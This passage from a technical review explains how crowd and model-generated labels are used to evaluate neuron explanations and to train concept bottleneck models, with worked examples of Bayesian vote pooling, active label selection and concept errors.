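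- All three say yes for 66 of the 100 images with a goat and for 22 of the 9,900 without one. The probability of a goat is 66/88, or about 0.75.
- Exactly two say yes for 30 images with a goat and for 437 without one. The probability is 30/467, or about 0.06.

A majority vote would accept every image in the second group, although about 94% of them contain no goat. The study instead uses the probability itself as the label. If π is the probability of the concept before anyone votes (the prior), η is the error rate and k of m raters say yes, Bayes' rule gives

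P(concept | votes) = π(1 − η)ᵏηᵐ⁻ᵏ / [π(1 − η)ᵏηᵐ⁻ᵏ + (1 − π)ηᵏ(1 − η)ᵐ⁻ᵏ]

The actual error rate was higher than 13%. *Beyond Top Activations* estimates it at about 23% for workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. At that error rate, three yeses raise a 1% prior to a probability of only 0.27.

The study uses two kinds of prior. The uniform prior is 0.05 for every image. The SigLIP prior varies by image with SigLIP's score for how well the description fits. The next table applies the formula with a 23% error rate, using 0.001 and 0.6 as example SigLIP priors.

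| Yes votes out of three | Prior 0.001 | Prior 0.05 | Prior 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.003 | 0.15 | 0.83 |
| 1 | under 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.31 |
| 0 | under 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.04 |

If SigLIP gives a very low probability that the concept is present, the final label barely changes even when three people all see the concept. This is reasonable if SigLIP's estimate is reliable, but it means the label is only partly a human judgement.

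The formula also assumes that raters err independently and that all images are equally difficult. Three people may all mistake the same sheep for a goat, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the formula implies. The researchers tried giving each image its own error rate, but this did slightly worse. They suggest that even nine ratings per image may be too few to estimate these rates.

### How much the method saves

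The estimated savings have shrunk since the first version of the study.

| | First version (2025) | Newest version (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Saving from guided sampling | about 30 times | about 13 times |
| Saving from pooling | about 5 times | about 3 times |
| Images per explanation | 90 | 180 |
| Raters per image | 2 | 3 |
| Cost of judging 1,000 explanations | $720 | $2,160 |
| Cost at the same accuracy without the method | $108,000 | about $90,000 |
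| Expected error, uniform prior | 16% | 25% |
| Expected error, SigLIP prior | 12% | 20% |

The total saving has fallen from 150 times to about 40 times, and a workshop poster by Oikarinen and colleagues gave an intermediate figure of about 60. The newest version uses three times as many ratings, but its expected error is still larger. The later figure of about 40 is the one to use, and it is still a considerable saving.

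Most of the reduction in ratings comes from choosing which images people rate. In a simulation with 23% of ratings wrong, random sampling with majority votes needed 40 times as many ratings as the full method to reach the same error. Random sampling with the pooling formula still needed 25 times as many.

The researchers also tested the method with real workers. For ten ResNet-50 units, nine workers judged each of 600 images, and the researchers compared the resulting correlations with those from ImageNet's labels. According to the supplement to *Beyond Top Activations*, SigLIP with no human ratings was as accurate in this test as about 800 human ratings per explanation pooled with the uniform prior. The main study collected only 540 per explanation, and at that budget human ratings alone were slightly less accurate than SigLIP alone. Combining the two was most accurate. The supplement recommends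 relying on human ratings alone only above about 1,000 ratings.

This comparison probably overstates how well SigLIP performs. The concepts were ImageNet classes that the researchers chose because they were fairly unambiguous, whereas real explanations include phrases such as "Vibrant Green Elements in Nature".

The workers also rated images quickly. Each task paid five cents for about 15 seconds' work on 15 images, or one second per image. On Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.27 for ResNet-50 and 0.19 for the other network in the main study. Three of the researchers reached 0.77 when they rated images for the ten test units. A few careful raters might therefore be better value than many quick ones, but the study doesn't compare the two at equal cost.

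### How people ranked the explainers

The main study compared five explainers on 100 random units from each of two networks, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a sequence of patches. The explainers were CLIP-Dissect, MAIA, Describe-and-Dissect, INVERT and Linear Explanations. INVERT picks its descriptions from labelled concepts. Linear Explanations fits concepts to a unit's whole range of activations, but was limited to one concept per unit in this study. The table gives the average correlations.

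| Explainer | ResNet-50, uniform prior | ResNet-50, SigLIP prior | ViT, uniform prior | ViT, SigLIP prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.126 | 0.180 | 0.102 | 0.245 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.102 | 0.136 | 0.093 | 0.157 |
| INVERT | 0.098 | 0.147 | 0.064 | 0.117 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.101 | 0.118 | 0.069 | 0.090 |
| MAIA | 0.088 | 0.099 | 0.056 | 0.126 |

Linear Explanations ranked first in every column, and also under simple majority voting. The two explainers that use language models to write descriptions, MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect, did no better than the simpler methods. *Beyond Top Activations* attributes this to uneven quality and to their focus on the strongest activations, which makes descriptions too specific. MAIA sometimes returned "Undetermined Selectivity" instead of a description. It also took an estimated 255 hours to explain one ResNet-50 layer, compared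 with about five minutes for CLIP-Dissect. These explainers ran on GPT-4o and a small Llama 3.1 model, both from 2024, and might do better with newer models.

None of the explainers did well. A correlation of 0.2 means the description accounts for about 4% of the variation in a unit's activations. Part of the reason is that one phrase cannot cover a polysemantic unit, such as one in ResNet-50 that activates on both trains and invertebrates. When SigLIP replaced the raters, letting Linear Explanations use several concepts per unit raised its average correlation on ResNet-50 from 0.241 to 0.377. Single phrases described some units better. For example, one ViT unit seemed to respond only to mountain goats, and its best description had a correlation above 0.5.

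### Whether SigLIP favours its own

Linear Explanations used SigLIP to choose its descriptions and a smaller model from the same family for the prior. If both models wrongly detect a goat on every rocky slope, the explainer may choose "goat" for a unit that responds to rocks, and the prior will then outweigh the answers of raters who see no goat. The weights in the sampling formula cannot correct this, because the error is in the labels.

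The results partly fit this worry. Under the uniform prior, Linear Explanations led CLIP-Dissect by 0.024 on ResNet-50 (p = 0.06) and 0.008 on the ViT (p = 0.43), and neither lead is significant. With the SigLIP prior, the leads grew to 0.045 (p = 0.002) and 0.088 (p = 0.004). The p-values come from the supplement to *Beyond Top Activations*.

But the SigLIP prior also helped explainers unconnected to SigLIP. On ResNet-50, it raised the average score by 51% for INVERT and 43% for Linear Explanations, and on the ViT, it more than doubled MAIA's average. Rating errors lower the correlation of a good explanation, so an accurate prior should raise scores generally. The published figures don't show how much of the extra lead comes from removing noise and how much from shared mistakes.

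The researchers repeated the analysis with SigLIP 2 as the prior and got nearly the same scores, but SigLIP 2 is too closely related for this result to be conclusive. They also tried CLIP and DINOv3 as guides, but did not report how the explainers ranked under either. DINOv3 would be the fairer choice, because CLIP would raise the same problem for CLIP-Dissect.

An even simpler control would have been to include in the human study the version of Linear Explanations that uses labelled concepts instead of SigLIP. This would have shown whether the method still ranks first without SigLIP. In the automated comparison that selected the five finalists, that version scored 0.179 on ResNet-50 and 0.270 on the ViT, a higher average than any finalist except its SigLIP counterpart.

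A separate test in the supplement judges the explanations without SigLIP. It uses each explainer's descriptions to find ResNet-50 units that might recognise classes from other image collections, then measures how well those units recognise them. Linear Explanations came first on all three collections, but its lead over CLIP-Dissect ranged from only 0.001 to 0.024, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect recognition scores 1. Overall, Linear Explanations is probably the best of the five explainers, but its advantage over CLIP-Dissect may be small.

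### Measuring an explanation instead of extending it

Like the 2017 question-answering system, this method concentrates human effort on a few chosen images. In that system, an answer could add a template to the graph and so change which photograph came next, whereas here the description stays fixed and the answers only determine its score.

The weights make such a score possible because they allow a sample to support an estimate for the whole collection. The 2017 system deliberately chose photographs that its graph explained badly and did not record how likely each one was to be chosen, so we can't use its answers to estimate what share of all the heads the finished graph would locate correctly.

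However, the best images for measuring an explanation are mostly poor for improving it. In the goat example, two images are coverage failures, meaning they activate the unit but contain no goat. They might show that the unit also responds to, say, antelopes. Sampling guided by SigLIP gives them very low probabilities because their products are small, so a sample of 20 would include one of them only about 5% of the time. Sampling by activation alone treats all ten active images alike, so about three of the 20 draws would be coverage failures.

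A study could serve both aims by setting aside part of its budget for these images, which SigLIP could help to find.

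## Spending a small budget of concept labels (2022–2026)

The raters in the crowd study judged descriptions of units that a network had formed by itself. In a concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, people choose the concepts first and then train a unit to detect each one. The model first predicts whether each concept, such as "hooked bill" or "black wings", is present in a photograph, then predicts the bird's species from those predictions alone. The second step is usually a weighted sum, so a user can see which concepts led to the answer.

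This only explains the answer if each unit responds to what people mean by its name. Training typically encourages this by minimising

answer error + λ × average concept error

where λ sets how much the concepts matter. The program can calculate the concept error only for image-concept pairs that someone has labelled. Without such labels, the "hooked bill" unit is free to respond to anything that helps to predict the species. The bird photographs of CUB200-2011 come with 112 concepts in their usual cleaned-up form, so the 4,796 training photographs in one common split need about 537,000 yes-or-no labels.

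People can answer questions about concepts at prediction time or during training. Suppose the model gives "hooked bill" a probability of 0.3 for a photograph of a hawk, and a person says that the bill is hooked. At prediction time, the program replaces 0.3 with 1 and recalculates the species, but the next hawk may get 0.3 again. During training, the program uses the answer to change the unit that produced the 0.3, which affects predictions for every later photograph.

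### Correcting one prediction

Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, let a trained model request the true values of a few concepts before it gives its answer. Their rule, CooP, scores each concept by

score = α × uncertainty + β × influence − γ × cost

Uncertainty is the entropy of the concept prediction. Influence is the expected change in the probability of the model's current top answer. The researchers tune the three weights on separate labelled images. The program queries the highest-scoring concept, inserts the reply, recalculates everything and repeats until the budget runs out.

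The printed formula for influence averages the probability over the possible replies before measuring the change, so opposite changes cancel. Suppose the model gives "crow" a probability of 0.6, and each of two concepts has a 50% chance of being present. The first concept would move the probability to 0.9 if present and 0.3 if absent. The average is still 0.6, so its influence is zero, even though either reply would change the probability by 0.3. The second would move the probability to 0.8 if present and leave it at 0.6 if absent, for an average of 0.7 and an influence of 0.1. If both labels cost the same, CooP would choose the second concept. Averaging the sizes of the changes instead would give influences of 0.3 and 0.1, so CooP would choose the first.

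Even so, the rule beat both random questions and the best fixed order of questions on bird photographs, chest X-rays and knee X-rays. The size of the gain is unclear, because the paper's abstract reports 5–10% after five questions and its results section reports 20–25%. A comparison method that could see the correct answers did noticeably better than CooP, so there is room for better rules.

For the chest X-rays, Chauhan and colleagues set the cost of asking about a moderately difficult concept at three times that of a very easy one, and the cost of asking about a very difficult concept at ten times. Anyone can spot a pacemaker or similar device, but some findings need a radiologist. Taking these costs into account gave better results for the same total cost.

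All the replies came from existing labels, which matters most for the birds because their labels describe the species rather than the individual photograph. If more than half of the crows have black wings, every photograph of a crow gets the label "black wings". In one example, CooP asked about the colour under a bird's tail, which was in shadow, and about the shape of its closed wings. The labels supply both answers, but a person with only the photograph could not. Part of the gain on birds may therefore disappear when real people answer the questions.

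### Spreading expert labels with a Gaussian process

Many recent concept bottleneck models take their training labels from CLIP or a similar model instead of people. These labels cost little but are often wrong. *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) tested three such models on four image collections. The average F1-score across a collection's concepts exceeded 0.6 in only one of the twelve results.

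Their own method, VH-CBM, does not use CLIP's opinion on whether a concept is present. It uses only CLIP's embeddings, the lists of numbers that the model computes for images, which tend to be close together for similar images. An expert labels a few images, and a Gaussian process spreads those labels to nearby ones. A Gaussian process is a statistical method that predicts a value at one point from known values at other points, and also estimates how uncertain each prediction is. It needs a measure of similarity between two embeddings a and b, which here is

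k(a, b) = α² · exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2ρ²)

The program learns α and ρ, which set the scale of the predictions and how far a label's influence reaches.

In a simplified case with one label, an expert confirms that a portrait shows a hat, which counts as a score of 1. The score for an unknown portrait starts at 0 with a variance of 1. If α is 1 and the label is exact, a portrait with similarity k to the labelled one gets a predicted score of k and a variance of 1 − k². At a similarity of 0.9, the score is 0.9 and the variance 0.19. At 0.1, the score is 0.1 and the variance 0.99, so the label gives almost no information about that portrait. The full method combines many labels, converts the scores into probabilities and feeds the concept scores to a weighted sum that predicts the final answer.

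The uncertainty can then guide the choice of labels. The experiments start with 40 randomly chosen images on which every concept has a label, then add labels in five rounds. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, each image has 39 concepts. The two ways of choosing labels in a round are:

- Random choice takes 60 images and labels all their concepts, which gives 60 × 39 = 2,340 labels.
- Active choice takes 95 random images, which have 95 × 39 = 3,705 image-concept pairs, and labels the 2,340 most uncertain pairs.

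Both end with 13,260 labels on CelebA, equivalent to fully labelling 340 images, or about 1.4% of the training set. One person would need about 3.7 hours to provide them at one second per label, the speed of the crowd workers in the previous section.

### Whether the choice of labels mattered

The next table gives the concept F1-scores after the last round, averaged over three runs. The ordinary concept bottleneck model learned from the same number of randomly chosen labels. DINO here means DINOv3, which does not process text.

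| Images | Ordinary model | CLIP, random | CLIP, active | DINO, random | DINO, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3d (computer-drawn objects) | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| CelebA (portraits) | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Derma (skin lesions) | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| CUB (birds) | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

Active choice raised the score by 0.01 to 0.03 with CLIP. With DINO, it lowered the score by 0.02 to 0.04 on three collections and made no difference on the fourth. Active and random choice did equally well on average across all eight comparisons. Debole and colleagues write that their uncertainty estimates lead to more useful questions with both networks, but the final scores support this only for CLIP.

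The embeddings made a much larger difference. Even with randomly chosen labels, VH-CBM beat the ordinary model by 0.07 to 0.19. The Gaussian process may account for little of this gain, because a simple linear classifier on the same embeddings, also given randomly chosen labels, was competitive with VH-CBM at the end. VH-CBM won only four of the eight comparisons.

The effect may be small partly because the active rule is not very selective. It selects 63% of the pairs in its pool for labeling and skips only the 37% with the lowest uncertainty. A larger pool would make the rule more selective, although Debole and colleagues report that small changes to the pool size made little difference. They draw the pool at random so that the labels do not cluster around a few similar images.

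Counting only labels also favours the active rule, which requires an expert to open 95 images instead of 60 and answer about 25 questions on each instead of 39. If the expert needs much longer to take in a new image than to answer one more question about it, the active rule takes more time for the same result. The study took its labels from the collections, so it did not measure anyone's time.

### Questions about what makes a response better

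Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to reward models in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*. A reward model scores a language model's responses, and developers use the scores to train the language model towards responses that people prefer. The scores usually come without an explanation, but Laguna and colleagues compute theirs as a weighted sum of ten concepts, including helpfulness, correctness, honesty and readability, with weights that depend on the prompt.

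Each question presents two responses to the same prompt and asks which is better on one concept, for example which is more honest. The study compared four rules for choosing the next question:

- random choice;
- variance, which picks the comparison whose predicted outcome is most uncertain;
- a weighted influence score, adapted from CooP, which adds a tenth of the variance to the concept's effect on the difference between the two rewards;
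- expected information gain, which measures how much the reply should reduce the model's uncertainty.

The last rule considers many plausible versions of the model, each with slightly different weights. Writing p for the probability that one version gives to the first response being better, the usual formula is

information gain = entropy(average p) − average entropy(p)

(The paper prints the two terms in the opposite order, which would make the gain negative.)

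Suppose that every version gives a probability of 0.5 for one pair of responses. Both terms are 1 bit, so the gain is zero. The two responses may be equally honest, in which case a reply would be close to random. For another pair, half of the versions give 0.95 and half give 0.05. The average probability is again 0.5, but the average entropy is only 0.29 bits, so the gain is 0.71 bits. A reply would show which half is right. A rule based on the average probability alone would treat the two pairs as equally uncertain.

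Over five runs, information gain improved concept accuracy fastest, followed by the influence score, while variance made no significant difference. The paper presents these results only as curves. Accuracy in predicting the preferred response was about the same under all four rules. Laguna and colleagues suggest that uncertainty about a concept is a better guide at prediction time, when the aim is to fix one case, than during training, when the label also has to improve the model on other cases.

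GPT-4o rather than people supplied all the concept labels, so the experiment shows how to reach agreement with GPT-4o sooner. People disagree with each other about honesty or helpfulness, so a rule that works with GPT-4o's consistent labels may work less well with theirs.

### A thousand labels for fourteen cents

A small budget covers many more labels if a language model supplies them. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) derives its concepts from the features of a sparse autoencoder trained on an existing image network, so the network has already learned them. GPT-4.1 names each feature from ten images that activate it strongly and ten that do not activate it. It then labels up to 1,000 images per concept by whether they show the concept.

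The feature's activations determine which images GPT-4.1 is given. Up to 500 are images that activate the feature, drawn from the strongest 5% if that group is large enough and otherwise taken in order from the strongest down. An equal number are inactive, half chosen at random and half because they closely resemble the active ones. The similar images help reveal when a name is too broad. GPT-4.1 judges 25 images at a time in a grid, which is much cheaper than judging them one at a time but slightly less accurate.

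The labels cost $0.14 per concept and the name another $0.02, or about $424 for the 2,648 concepts that the method found in ImageNet. The crowd workers in the previous section earned five cents for 15 images, about 24 times this method's cost per label.

De Santis and colleagues use the labels to train a new concept layer on the frozen network, because they regard each name as only a hypothesis about what the feature does. In the earlier example of a unit that responds to 20 dog faces and 30 cupcakes, GPT-4.1 would probably choose the name "dog faces" and then mark the 30 cupcakes as lacking the concept. The new unit would learn to ignore cupcakes, so the name would describe it more accurately but still wouldn't explain the original feature. The question-answering system of 2017 instead changed the explanation and left the network's units alone.

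The 30 cupcakes are also coverage failures the program has already found, but the published method does not include asking a person what they show or using them to extend the feature's explanation.

With about five concepts accounting for 95% of each decision, the new model identified 73.7% of the birds correctly, compared with 76.7% for the original network. On ImageNet, the new model scored 72.2% and the original 76.2%. These results do not confirm that the concepts match their names. De Santis and colleagues found that models trained with random words in place of the concepts still did much better than chance, because the concept units can carry other information about the answer. They also note that their concept-prediction scores measure agreement with GPT-4.1's labels, which may be wrong.

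### Adding concepts where the current set fails

Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *AnyBottle*, spend nothing on concept labels. Their method also takes its concepts from a sparse autoencoder, but selects only those that the task requires. It compares two predictors built on the same frozen network. The teacher uses the full embeddings and is hard to interpret, while the student uses only the concepts selected so far. Each round has four steps:

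1. The program fits the teacher's outputs as a weighted sum of the student's concepts plus a constant. The part that remains unexplained is the residual.
2. It takes the images with the largest residuals and finds the regions that influence the teacher but not the student.
3. It makes a shortlist of unused concepts that are strongly active in those regions on several images.
4. It adds the concept whose activations best match the residual, then retrains the student.

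For a single output, with c for a concept's activations on all the images and r for the residuals, the score in the fourth step is

score = |Σ cᵢrᵢ| / √(Σ cᵢ²)

In the following example, six images have residuals of 3, 3, −1, −1, −2 and −2 for the output "chainsaw". The student underrates the first two images most. Each candidate concept has an activation of 1 on the images listed for it and 0 on the others.

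| Candidate | Active on images | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Toothed chain | 1, 2 | 6/√2 = 4.2 |
| Orange plastic | 1 | 3/√1 = 3.0 |
| Hand-held tool | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4/√4 = 2.0 |
| Outdoor light | all six | 0/√6 = 0 |

The toothed chain is the best choice because it covers both failures and nothing else. The 2017 rule served a similar purpose by favouring badly explained photographs that had many similar ones. In an actual run on ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, the eleventh round added a toothed-chain concept that helped recognise chainsaws, and the fifteenth added a small-sphere concept that helped recognise golf balls.

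The choice clearly mattered here. Across six image collections, the full method used an average of 145 concepts and came within 0.4 percentage points of the teacher's accuracy. With random selection, it used 231 concepts and fell 2.1 points short. The images that activated each concept also had more in common under the full method.

Stammer and colleagues acknowledge that the method copies the teacher's mistakes. If the teacher recognises chainsaws partly by the forest behind them, the method adds a "trees" concept to the set because it reduces the residual. The method also cannot add a concept that the sparse autoencoder lacks. An automated agent proposes names for the concepts afterwards, but Stammer and colleagues still want a person to check them. They argue that this is practical because there are only a few dozen names to check. Some collections are that small, but the average is 145.

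### Concepts that are confidently wrong

Choosing questions by uncertainty relies on the model being less certain where it is wrong. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, review a class of errors for which this often fails. Suppose a driving model learns from correct decisions and the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light". If it mistakes pedestrians for red lights and vice versa, every decision is still correct. Training doesn't penalise the mix-up, and the model can become very confident about both concepts. A program that asks only about uncertain concepts will then ask about neither. The error shows up when the rule changes, for instance if an ambulance may pass a red light when nobody is crossing.

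VH-CBM avoids this problem because it learns its concepts only from concept labels, not from the final answers. But it can still make confident mistakes, because two portraits that differ only in a small earring may have almost identical embeddings. If an expert labels the first "no earrings", the Gaussian process will predict the same for the second with little uncertainty. In the simplified case above, the variance depends only on how close the labelled portraits are, not on their labels.

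Good calibration does not rule this out. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 95% of its predictions made with 95% confidence are correct. By this standard, VH-CBM did far better than the ordinary concept bottleneck model. But if a well-calibrated model made 1,000 predictions with 95% confidence, about 50 would be wrong, and all of those could involve small earrings. The active rule skips the most certain pairs in each pool, so it would be slow to find these errors.

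Information gain helps only if the versions of the model disagree. Marconato and colleagues describe a check that makes disagreement more likely. It trains several models separately until each gives the right answers, then compares their concepts. If the concepts can be mixed up in many ways, the models probably won't all mix them up in the same way. Agreement is weaker evidence, since the models could still share a mistake.

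More labels do not guarantee a solution either. In the worst case, ruling out every mix-up requires labels for every combination of concepts, and 39 yes-or-no concepts have about 550 billion combinations. If the images of each concept form a clearly separate group in the embeddings, one labelled example per concept can rule out as many mix-ups as full labelling. But on a realistic driving task, neither full labelling nor one example per concept removed all the mix-ups.

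A person can look for confident mistakes, as users of ConceptExtract do, or the program can use some of its questions to check randomly chosen confident predictions. If 20% of a concept's confident predictions are wrong, labeling 11 of them at random gives about a 90% chance of finding at least one error. Doing this for all 39 concepts in CelebA takes 429 labels, less than a fifth of one round. If only 5% are wrong, the same chance requires 45 labels per concept, or three-quarters of a round.
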